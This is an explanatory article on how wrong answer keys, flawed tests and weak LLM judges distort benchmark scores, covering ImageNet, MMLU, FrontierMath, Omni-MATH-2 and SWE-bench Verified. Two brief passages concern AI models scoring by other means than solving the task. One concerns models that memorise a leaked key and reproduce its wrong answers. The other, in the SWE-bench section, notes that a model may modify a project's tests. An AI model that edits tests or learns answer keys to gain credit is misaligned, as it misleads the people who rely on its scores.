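The assumption that errors are random fails when a model has learned the mistakes in the key. This can happen if the same people or programs labelled both the training and test data, or if the key leaked into the training data. A model and a question's author can also independently take the same plausible but wrong shortcut.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option questions, 65 have wrong keys. Model A is the 95% model from above. Model B is weaker, but it has learned many of the key's mistakes.

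| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the key is right (935 questions) | 888 | 870 |
| Correct answers where the key is wrong (65 questions) | 62 | 20 |
| Answers that match a wrong key | 1 | 40 |
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Recorded accuracy | 88.9% | 91.0% |

Model B scores two points higher although it is six points less accurate. A model gains from wrong keys if, on those questions, it gives the keyed answer more often than the right one. A model that had memorised the whole key would score 100%, but its true accuracy would be at most 93.5%. If a known share e of a benchmark's keys is wrong, a score well above 1 − e is therefore a warning sign of memorisation.

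### Ten test sets in 2021

The best-known measurement of wrong keys predates today's language models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Each item has a label, such as "tiger" for a photograph or "positive" for a film review, and a model gets credit for predicting that label.

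Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they first used confident learning to pick out suspicious ones. This method takes a model's estimated probability for each possible label, on items the model hasn't trained on. It uses these probabilities to estimate how often items of each true class carry each given label, and hence how many labels are wrong. It then flags that number of items, choosing those whose given label is least probable compared with the best alternative. A photograph labelled "cheetah" to which the model assigns a 5% probability of cheetah and 90% of tiger would rank near the top.

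Five workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at each flagged item. They could choose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five said the given label applied. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged items.

| Dataset | Content | Flagged items checked | Errors confirmed | Estimated error rate |
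|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small images | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The average error rate across all ten test sets was at least 3.3%. The true rate could be higher because workers saw only flagged items. Experts later reviewed a sample of ImageNet that included unflagged photographs, spending about 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They found problems with 16% of the unflagged photographs, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to about 20%.

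Many of the 2,916 confirmed ImageNet errors aren't wrong keys in the sense of the formula. Only 1,428 had a clear replacement label. In another 597, workers saw both the labelled object and the one the model had suggested. A model that names the second object is right but gets no credit, though the key isn't exactly wrong. Among the unflagged photographs, only 3.2% had clear-cut errors.

### How mislabelled images changed the ranking

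When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels, the ranking of 34 models on the full ImageNet test hardly changed, as the formula predicts when errors are random and few. But on the mislabelled photographs alone, the order nearly reversed, because the larger models had been getting credit for reproducing the wrong labels. NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first.

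To see when this would matter for a whole benchmark, the researchers removed correctly labelled photographs at random, which raised the share of mislabelled ones, and compared models by their accuracy on corrected labels. ResNet-50 beat the smaller ResNet-18 at the original share of 2.9%, but ResNet-18 overtook it at about 9%. The larger models still led on the original labels, so anyone without the corrected labels would have chosen the worse model.

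Accuracy on the mixed set is the average of accuracy on the mislabelled photographs and accuracy on the rest, weighted by their shares. If the two models tie when 9% of the photographs are mislabelled, ResNet-18's lead on those photographs must be about ten times (0.91/0.09) ResNet-50's lead on the rest.

How the researchers selected the photographs may explain part of the reversal. A ResNet-50 flagged the suspicious ImageNet labels, and a photograph entered the comparison only if workers preferred the label that this model suggested. That favours models with predictions similar to ResNet-50's, probably including ResNet-18, over NASNet, but it doesn't easily explain why ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50. Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open. Large models may fit the errors in the training labels more closely or be less robust to the change in labels, or developers may have tuned their designs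 on the flawed test labels.

### MMLU and its partial replacement

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was a standard measure of language models for years before anyone audited it systematically. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, who had been running experiments on the test, checked it informally. *Broken Benchmark MMLU*, a forum post about that work, lists ambiguous and wrong sets of answers, as well as questions missing crucial context, apparently because of copying errors. One commenter guessed that only 1–2% of MMLU's labels were wrong, compared with roughly 10% in most crowdsourced four-option datasets.

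Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. They re-annotated 5,700 questions by hand, an average of 100 for each of the 57 subjects. Error rates varied widely by subject, and 57% of the virology questions they examined contained errors.

Their categories show how much a single error rate can hide:

- With a wrong key, another option is the right answer. This is the case that the formula describes.
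- With several correct options, for instance when one is a synonym of another, a model can answer correctly and still lose credit.
- With no correct option, true accuracy isn't defined, and any credit is an accident. Some of these questions may have started with five options and lost the right one when someone cut them to four.

Other questions or options are too unclear to answer reliably. The 88.9% worked out above is therefore what a 95% model would score if every faulty question had a wrong key. The model's score would fall less if half of the faulty questions instead had two correct options and it chose between them evenly.

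The re-annotated questions form a dataset called MMLU-Redux, which covers every subject but only 5,700 of the original questions. Gema and colleagues have opened it to further annotation. Scores on MMLU-Redux differ significantly from those originally reported. Comparing an old MMLU score with an MMLU-Redux score mixes the effect of the corrected key with the effect of a different selection of questions. Scoring the same outputs against both keys on those 5,700 questions isolates the effect of the corrections.

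### FrontierMath, from 5% to 42%

MMLU's questions were collected at scale, and ImageNet's labels are the kind a passer-by could check. FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, looked like the opposite case. Epoch AI developed the problems with over 60 mathematicians, and other experts checked each one for correctness and ambiguity (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Most problems take a specialist hours or days. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, which Epoch AI added later, is research mathematics.

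A model answers by submitting a short Python function that returns a number or a mathematical object, and a script checks the result. The answers are large or complicated enough that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. By the formula, wrong keys should very rarely cause false positives and should instead deny models credit for correct answers.

When FrontierMath launched, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20, which Besiroglu and colleagues called comparable to ImageNet's error rate. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%. That figure includes fatally ambiguous problems as well as those with errors in the answer key or the checking script. By 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and it used 10% as a conservative estimate.

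Epoch AI pooled every run of every model it had and found at least one correct solution for 57% of the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. It guessed that more runs would raise this to 70% at most. Of the other 30%, it attributed 10 percentage points to errors, which left 20% of the problems probably out of reach for the models of the time.

*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026 while evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which deserved credit for both. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI regraded existing answers, and five OpenAI models or settings gained a point. The other was in the problem statement. Answers to the faulty version are weak evidence of whether a model can solve the corrected one, so Epoch AI reran the problem on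 every model that had scored over 10%, and two solved it. With 48 private problems in Tier 4, each correction was worth about two percentage points.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes.

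| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The final share of faulty problems was higher than the one in the May notice. Tier 4 had a slightly lower error rate than Tiers 1–3, but its errors were harder to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, compared with 5 of 128 in Tiers 1–3.

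### Scores before and after the revision

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the corrected problems, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Before the revision, GPT-5.4 Pro had set the record with 50% and 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Because these are different models, the gap reflects both improved mathematical ability and the corrected answer keys.

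Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from a consultancy, gives Tier 4 scores for two systems before and after the v2 update, taken partly from a secondary leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 35.4% to 72.5%, and Google's AI co-mathematician from 48% to 75.6%. Google's system scored higher both times, but the comparison isn't strict because it ran without the usual limits on computation when it scored 48%.

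The formula gives a rough check on these numbers. If all the faults in Tier 4 acted as wrong keys, e was 0.38 and each old score should be about 62% of the new one. That predicts an old score of 47% for the AI co-mathematician, close to the actual 48%, and 45% for GPT-5.5, ten points above its actual old score. GPT-5.5 originally solved 17 problems. Crediting it with all 12 repaired problems and dropping the seven removed ones from the total would bring it to 29 out of 41, or 71%. So the corrections can explain nearly all of its gain only if it solved practically every repaired problem. Luck probably contributed, since the new score has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

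The same reasoning weakens the estimate from October 2025. With errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, a perfect model could have scored as little as 57%, the same share that at least one model had already solved. Some faulty problems may still have credited correct answers, so models had not necessarily solved every sound problem by then. But the unsolved problems were poor evidence of what models couldn't do. GPT-5.4 Pro's recorded score of 50% could correspond to a true accuracy as high as 87%.

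The revision also bears on whether the key had leaked. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems and solutions. If its models had learned the key, they would have repeated its wrong answers and lost points when Epoch AI corrected them. Instead, GPT-5.5 doubled its score. Epoch AI had earlier looked for leaks by comparing scores on the problems OpenAI could see with scores on those held back. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the shared set and 42% of the held-out set. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the shared set and 55% of the held-out set. Neither difference was statistically significant. But those comparisons used the old keys, and if one set had more faults than the other, that could have hidden a real difference or produced a false one.

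### Why expert-written keys failed

When a problem has a single exact answer, one slip anywhere in a long calculation can make the answer key wrong. If a solution has 20 steps and the author has a 2% chance of an error at each, the final answer will be wrong about a third of the time. Using large integers as answers to prevent guessing makes this worse, because a key that is off by one will match no correct solution. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary by abvx, lists lost signs, off-by-one errors and correct ideas that authors transferred wrongly into the checking code. It gives no source for the list, but these are the errors one would expect.

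Expert review didn't catch these errors. If 42% of problems have errors, a careful review of 20 random ones should find about eight. The chance of finding at most one is around 1 in 3,500, so the early estimate of one in 20 probably wasn't due to bad luck in the sample. Unless the first problems were much better than the later ones, the second reviews detected only about one error in eight. That isn't surprising for problems that take days to solve. A reviewer can read the author's solution and find the argument convincing without checking the number, which would require working it out again independently.

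Epoch AI keeps nearly all the FrontierMath problems private so that models can't train on them, which also means that few people can notice mistakes. Mistakes in public problems can go unreported too. In a discussion under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader reported that the first public sample problem, on Artin's primitive root conjecture, made no sense as stated. Apparently nobody had told the authors before. The problem's author confirmed that the statement contained a nonsensical formula.

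### Why the errors surfaced late

When models were weak, their failures gave auditors almost no information about whether the answer key was right. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 open-ended problems, 42% have wrong keys, and models solve those problems as often as the ones with right keys.

| True accuracy | Correct answers credited | Correct answers rejected | All rejections | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
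|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 8 | 988 | 1% |
| 50% | 290 | 210 | 710 | 30% |
| 87% | 505 | 365 | 495 | 74% |

At FrontierMath's launch, no model solved more than 2% of the problems. Someone who investigated a hundred rejected answers would have found about one that was correct, after much expert work. Once models are as good as the best ones of 2026, most rejections point to a fault in the benchmark. Reviewers can then find likely faults with little effort by looking at the problems a strong model fails, particularly those where several models agree on an answer that isn't in the key. Statistical methods can screen for such patterns. Agreement between related models is weaker evidence, since they may share a mistake.

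Strong models can also do some of the checking, by solving the problem from scratch or reading through the author's solution. Human review is still necessary because the models being tested would otherwise help write their own answer key. If auditors replaced the reference answer wherever models disagreed with it, any mistake the models shared would become the new reference answer, and scores would rise even though the models were wrong. Auditors who start from disagreements also miss problems where the model and the key are wrong in the same way, so the error rates they report are probably too low. Confident learning had this limitation in 2021.

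Benchmarks in physics have had problems like FrontierMath's. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers reviewed models' answers on six physics benchmarks. In most of the audited cases marked incorrect, the fault lay with the grader, the reference solution or an ambiguous question. The reviewers' corrections raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over four attempts from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter theory problems.

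Wrong keys account for only part of those gains, because the experts also fixed grading errors and repaired or excluded flawed questions. Exclusion alone can raise a score substantially. If a model gets 47 of 100 questions right and auditors drop 20 flawed ones that it failed, its score rises to 59% with no verdict changed. Whether this is fair depends on whether the auditors checked the questions the model passed just as closely. In October 2026, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI was starting its own benchmark auditing initiative.

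## Omni-MATH-2: separating dataset errors from judge errors

In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) tried to measure dataset errors and judge errors separately, which the physics reviewers did not attempt. They repaired or set aside the faulty problems in a mathematics benchmark, then had two LLM judges grade the same answers to the remaining problems. Any difference between the two sets of scores must come from the judges.

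Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) collected 4,428 problems from olympiads and other competitions for the benchmark *Omni-MATH*. About a quarter of the 200 reference answers they sampled were free text or complicated formulas that a rule can't easily extract, so they used GPT-4o as the judge. They also trained a cheaper judge, Omni-Judge, by fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts. On 100 answers that people had also marked, GPT-4o matched the human verdict on 98 and Omni-Judge on 86.

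### Repairing the problem statements

A PhD-level mathematician read all 4,428 problems twice. The revision, Omni-MATH-2, edited 647 of them (14.6%). Some edits only repaired formatting, while others restored missing information, such as the setup from part a of a problem whose parts b and c had become separate entries. The mathematician also gave one or more tags to 247 problems (5.6%) that are unsuited to a judge that compares a final answer with a reference answer.

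| Tag | Problems | Why comparing final answers fails |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 61 | The contest problem had a figure, which most entries lack |
| Proof | 115 | The reference answer is a phrase such as "Proven", and the judge ignores the proof itself |
| Estimation | 54 | The contest gave partial credit for close estimates |
| Should delete | 25 | The entry is empty, a duplicate or otherwise unusable |

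One image problem refers to a missing figure and can't be solved without it. GPT-5 correctly replied that information was missing, but Omni-Judge marked the reply incorrect because it didn't match the reference answer. GPT-5 replied this way to 28 of the 61 image problems, and a manual check confirmed that the text of those problems lacked the necessary information. Omni-Judge marked 27 of the 28 replies incorrect, and GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, marked all 28 incorrect. A better judge of equivalence wouldn't help, since the replies do differ from the reference answers. A model could get credit only by guessing or remembering the reference answer.

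One estimation problem asks how many "almost-square" integers there are up to a million. GPT-5 answered 143,498, and the exact number is 130,348. Under the problem's scoring formula, GPT-5's estimate earns 18.44 points out of 25, but Omni-Judge gave it no credit. Faulty problems can also produce undeserved credit. One asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a particular contest, which nobody could work out without the question papers. GPT-5 answered 22, which matches the reference answer, but the problem may have been in its training data.

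A model that solved every untagged problem but got no credit on the 247 tagged ones would score 94.4%. Ballon and colleagues don't report how the same models score on the unrevised problems, so the effect of the other edits is unknown. They also didn't systematically check the reference answers, so some of those for the 4,181 untagged problems are still wrong.

### Two judges, two rankings

Five leading models of late 2025 answered the 4,181 problems. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini then graded every answer.

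| Model | Accuracy by GPT-5 mini | Accuracy by Omni-Judge | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.93% | 83.43% | −6.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.87% | 86.99% | +0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 84.53% | 83.47% | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 82.95% | 77.45% | −5.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.29% | 74.93% | −4.36 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads Kimi K2 Thinking by 3.1 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and trails it by 3.6 with Omni-Judge. The two models' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap with either judge. A researcher using only one of these judges would therefore have found a statistically significant gap, but its direction would have depended on the judge.

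Omni-Judge lowered one model's score by 6.5 points and left another's unchanged. If its error rates had been the same for every model, it would have kept the models in order. The gap between the judges was widest in calculus, which has only 203 problems, and next widest in algebra, which has 1,876. For all five models, the gap was widest on the hardest quarter of the problems.

The study doesn't establish why some models lost more than others. Habits of notation are one plausible reason, as they were on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Omni-Judge may also have handled long responses worse, because Ballon and colleagues ran it with a context limit of 4,096 tokens, which has to hold the instructions, the problem and the model's whole response. The two judges also had different prompts, so the table compares two grading setups (judge, prompt and settings) rather than the judges alone.

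Omni-Judge's reliability already varied in 2024 with the model it was grading. Gao and colleagues compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's on answers from eight models, and agreement ranged from 82% to 96%. Other judges' reliability varies too. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on flawed answers to 200 questions, with one set written by GPT-4o and another by Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o rated the two sets about equally subtle, but every judge was less accurate on Claude's answers, by 17.8 points on average. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), judges ranked several answers to the same question. When few of the answers were correct, the judges ranked them worse than chance because they preferred plausible wrong ones.

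### Inside a one-point difference

GPT-5's two scores differ by 1.06 points, or about 44 problems, which Ballon and colleagues call negligible. Yet the judges disagreed on 338 of its answers, so most of the disagreements must have cancelled out in the total. The two scores and the number of disagreements are enough to estimate how many went each way.

| | Omni-Judge: correct | Omni-Judge: incorrect |
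|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini: correct | 3,343 | 191 |
| GPT-5 mini: incorrect | 147 | 500 |

Two PhD-level mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 disagreements to see which judge was mathematically right. They traced 14 to the dataset: 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and three ill-posed problems that the revision had missed. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. Based on the published counts, this appears to mean 81 errors by Omni-Judge and three by GPT-5 mini. The 95% interval is about 90% to 99% because there are so few cases. Omni-Judge mainly failed by misjudging whether two answers were equivalent.

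Omni-Judge misjudged answers in both directions. It accepted an answer that GPT-5 mini rejected in about 43% of their disagreements, so a typical sample of 100 disagreements would contain about 43 such acceptances. Experts checked 100 disagreements and found Omni-Judge wrong in 86, counting dataset errors. Even if the other 14 were all acceptances, about 29 of its acceptances would still be false positives.

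The 96.4% is a rate among disagreements, and Omni-Judge's overall error rate is much lower. If Omni-Judge was wrong in 86% of the 338 disagreements, it made about 291 errors in 4,181 verdicts, or 7%. By the same calculation, GPT-5 mini made about 41 errors, or 1%. Both rates are minimums because they exclude errors that the two judges share.

Errors shared by both judges could be common. Both judges rejected about 500 of GPT-5's answers, and the experts checked none of these. If the answer key gives the wrong number, two judges that follow it will both reject the right one, so there will be no disagreement to reveal the error. The 11 faulty keys in the sample were found only because one judge had not followed the key. If 100 of the 500 joint rejections were mistaken, GPT-5's true accuracy would be 2.4 percentage points higher than the experts' corrections alone indicate.

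Checking some of the agreements as well would reveal such errors. Feng, Zhang and Chen did this for 998 answers to general-knowledge questions in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). They had people label all 167 answers on which their own grader disagreed with at least one of three LLM judges, plus 233 chosen at random from the rest, and weighted the results to represent the whole set. They estimated that about 30% of the answers that the original dataset marked incorrect were factually correct.

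### Two formulas for the same number

One disagreement turned on whether these two expressions are equal for every positive integer n:

⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉ and Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), summed over i from 1 to n

The brackets on the left mean "round up to the next whole number". For n = 4, the left side is 20/3 rounded up, which is 7. The terms on the right are 1, 3, 2 and 1, which also add up to 7.

For the general proof, let m be the largest whole number that is at most (n + 2)/3. Then 2i − 1 is the smaller of the two quantities as long as i is at most m. The first m terms are the odd numbers from 1 to 2m − 1, which add up to m². The remaining terms count down from n − m to 1 and add up to (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2. If n = 3k, then m = k and the total is k² + k(2k + 1) = k(3k + 1), which is exactly n(n + 1)/3. The cases n = 3k + 1 and n = 3k + 2 work the same way, but only n = 3k + 1 needs rounding.

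GPT-5 mini accepted the model's answer, but Omni-Judge rejected it, which was a false negative even though the reference answer was right. The two mathematicians confirmed the equality with help from a panel of five language models. Most graders don't have that help, but calculating both sides for the first ten values of n would have given strong evidence that they were equal. A judge that can run code could do this quickly.

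### When a wrong key meets an obedient judge

Another problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 answered that the solutions are the infinitely many pairs satisfying m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). The reference answer is incomplete, since (9, 2) is also a solution: 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, which divides 9² + 2² = 85.

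The stored solution starts from a pair with the smallest possible sum and shows that one of its numbers must be 1. That argument finds only the smallest solutions, but the key gives them as the complete list. Each leads to larger solutions, since replacing m with 5n − m gives another solution whenever the result is positive. For example, (1, 2) leads to (9, 2).

Following its instructions, GPT-5 mini marked GPT-5's answer incorrect because the answer included pairs missing from the key. Omni-Judge marked it correct because the four pairs in the key were among the solutions. But Omni-Judge's instructions also required it to reject the answer, since the extra pairs meant that the answer didn't match the key.

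| Judge | Verdict | Compared with the key | Compared with the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Incorrect | Right | False negative |
| Omni-Judge | Correct | False positive | Right |

An error in the answer key and an error in Omni-Judge's comparison cancelled out. In the 14 disagreements that involved dataset errors, GPT-5 mini was wrong nine times and Omni-Judge five times, so the weaker judge did better on these problems.

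A weak judge can correct some of the errors caused by bad keys and still make more errors overall. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 open-ended problems correctly, and 5% of the keys are wrong. An obedient judge, which always follows the key and compares answers perfectly, accepts 855 of the correct answers and rejects the 45 that conflict with a wrong key. A weak judge accepts 95% of the answers that match the key and 20% of those that don't. It accepts 9 of those 45 answers but rejects the other 36, along with 43 correct answers that match a sound key, and it accepts 20 wrong answers. The recorded scores are 85.5% with the obedient judge and 84.1% with the weak one, almost as close as GPT-5's two scores, although the weak judge gave 99 wrong verdicts and the obedient one 45.

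Some judge models follow a wrong reference answer more closely than others. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers in four sets of factual questions with wrong ones and counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the new reference. With random replacements on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The paper treats departing from the reference as the failure. That makes sense if the reference is right or deliberately unusual, but a judge that follows the reference as closely as GPT-5 did would also mark correct answers wrong almost every time the reference is wrong, producing false negatives.

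Letting judges overrule the reference answer works only if they can determine the correct answer, which on an olympiad problem means solving it. For factual questions, Feng, Zhang and Chen propose a grader that accepts answers that match the reference and otherwise consults evidence retrieved from Wikipedia. On average, it gave correct answers 0.08 less than full credit, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 less for three judges that saw only the references. It was no stricter on wrong answers, giving them an average credit of 0.07, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 for the same three judges. For new mathematics problems, such a grader would rarely find an encyclopedia entry to consult.

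### Can a weak judge saturate a benchmark?

Ballon and colleagues argue that a benchmark can saturate because its judge is too weak, well before models have solved it. A definition from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, makes the claim testable. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level that seems attainable. Their index of saturation is

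S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by its standard error. An S near 1 means that the top scores have bunched together. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the standard error uses the square root of the number of questions, here about 65, in place of the full 4,181.

The gap between first and fifth place is 10.6 points with GPT-5 mini's scores (S is about 0.06) and 12.1 points with those of Omni-Judge, the weaker judge (S is about 0.04). Both S values are in the range that Akhtar and colleagues call low. The five scores therefore show the weaker judge changing the order of models that the benchmark could still separate, but not causing saturation in this sense. The changed order is arguably worse than saturation, because readers can't detect it from that judge's scores alone. *Precise but Uncoupled* (July 2026) still described the cleaned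 problems as far from saturated, though it cited only the two Omni-MATH papers for this.

The claim is easier to defend as a prediction about better models. A perfect model's score can't exceed the judge's sensitivity to its answers. Omni-Judge accepted 83.43% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers, and GPT-5 mini accepted 89.93%. If GPT-5 mini's figure is about right, Omni-Judge's sensitivity for Gemini was at most 0.8343/0.8993, or 93%. A future Gemini that solved every problem and wrote its answers in the same way would score at most 93%. The same calculation sets no limit below 100% for Kimi K2 Thinking, so the ceiling could differ between models.

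Omni-Judge may be no less accurate now than it was in 2024. It disagreed with people on 14 of 100 answers then, and it misgrades at least 7% of GPT-5's answers now. But the scores of the models being compared are now closer together. The 15 models in the original study scored between 14% and 61%, and Omni-Judge ranked the ones it graded in the same order as GPT-4o did. The five newer models are within 11 points of each other when GPT-5 mini grades them, so an error of 6.5 points on one of them can change its rank.

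Judges can also lose accuracy on answers from newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on mathematics answers from weaker models and tested them on answers from stronger ones. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points in all nine combinations of base model and training method, and training on the stronger models' answers instead improved accuracy every time. These judges chose the better of two answers without seeing a reference, a harder task than Omni-Judge's.

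A judge with a reference answer doesn't have to be smarter than the model it grades. GPT-5 mini graded the larger GPT-5 with few known errors, and Omni-Judge could have avoided many of its mistakes without advanced mathematics. In one problem, the reference answer for the height of a cone is 1/2 + √93/6, and GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6 inches. Omni-Judge marked this wrong, although GPT-5 had only put the fractions over a common denominator.

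## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: tests that reject working code

A mathematics problem usually has one correct value, even if it can be written in many ways, so a grader can compare an output with a stored answer. A bug can have many good fixes that share almost no text, so coding benchmarks run the code and test what it does. The best-known benchmarks take their tests from real software projects, whose developers wrote them for purposes other than grading AI outputs.

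### How hidden tests grade a patch

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on an issue (a reported problem) that a developer fixed in a pull request, a proposed change that also included tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and it has to write a patch, a change to the code that fixes the problem. The developer's own fix, called the gold patch, is the reference solution.

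According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a program grades the model's patch by applying it and running two sets of tests that the model never sees. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the model fixed the problem. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass before and after the gold patch, so they check whether the model broke anything else. The patch gets credit only if it passes every test in both sets.

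A patch is rejected if it fails any test, so small error rates in individual tests add up. If a task has ten tests and each wrongly fails 2% of working patches, independently of the others, together they reject about 18% of working patches.

The tests are also biased toward the original fix. A developer who writes tests for a pull request wants to show that this particular fix works, and can freely use its function names and error messages. This causes no trouble in the project, where the tests and the fix arrive together, but it can make the tests reject a different fix that also works.

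In one SWE-bench task, a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored its "copy" setting. In a discussion the model can't see, the developers decided to retire the setting, so the test requires a deprecation warning with their exact wording. A patch that made the setting work would fail.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers per task. At least one reviewer raised a serious objection to the tests in 61.1% of tasks and to the description in 38.3%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. A single objection was enough to discard a task, so these percentages probably overstate how many tasks were faulty, and OpenAI called the filter "overzealous". GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. Scores also rose within each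 level of difficulty, so an easier selection of tasks can't account for the whole gain.

### A missing name and two missing issues

Some faulty tests survived that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples.

The task pylint-4551 comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user wanted the diagrams to use type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of value a variable holds. For a variable declared as "a: str = None", the diagram should show "a : String". The gold patch did this using a new function, get_annotation, and the test file begins by importing that function by name.

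The issue never mentions the function name that the tests import. A model could put the same logic in a function called read_type_hint, or add it to an existing function, and produce the diagrams the user wanted. Python would still stop with an error at the import line, before running any test in the file, so the patch would fail whether or not its diagrams were right.

The task sympy-18199 concerns nthroot_mod, a function in the algebra library SymPy that is meant to find numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the root x = 0 when p divides a. In the user's example, n is 5, a is 17² and p is 17, so 0 is a root because 0⁵ and 17² both leave remainder 0. A short check for this case fixes the reported bug.

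But the original pull request fixed three issues, and the task describes only this one. The pull request also made the function support composite moduli (values of p that aren't prime), which takes a different algorithm. For instance, x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15 if x is 1, 4, 11 or 14. To find all four, a program can split 15 into 3 and 5, solve for each, and combine the results. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

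Both rejections are false negatives if the standard is the task description. Some strict tests can be defended because professional programmers also have to work out unstated requirements from a project's conventions. For example, a test might expect a new error message to follow the style of the existing ones. The Pylint test can't be defended this way, because reading the old code can't reveal the name of a function that nobody had written yet.

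Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a related failure. A model might rename a method and update the project's tests to match, producing sound code that fails the original tests. To prevent this, Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests.

### 82 of 500 tasks

OpenAI found the two examples when it audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

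| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce unstated implementation details ("narrow") | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the task doesn't describe ("wide") | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and an unfair test is one reason a strong model might fail, so flaws should be much more common here than in the other tasks. The audit doesn't support applying the same rate to all 500 tasks, which would make 297 of them faulty.

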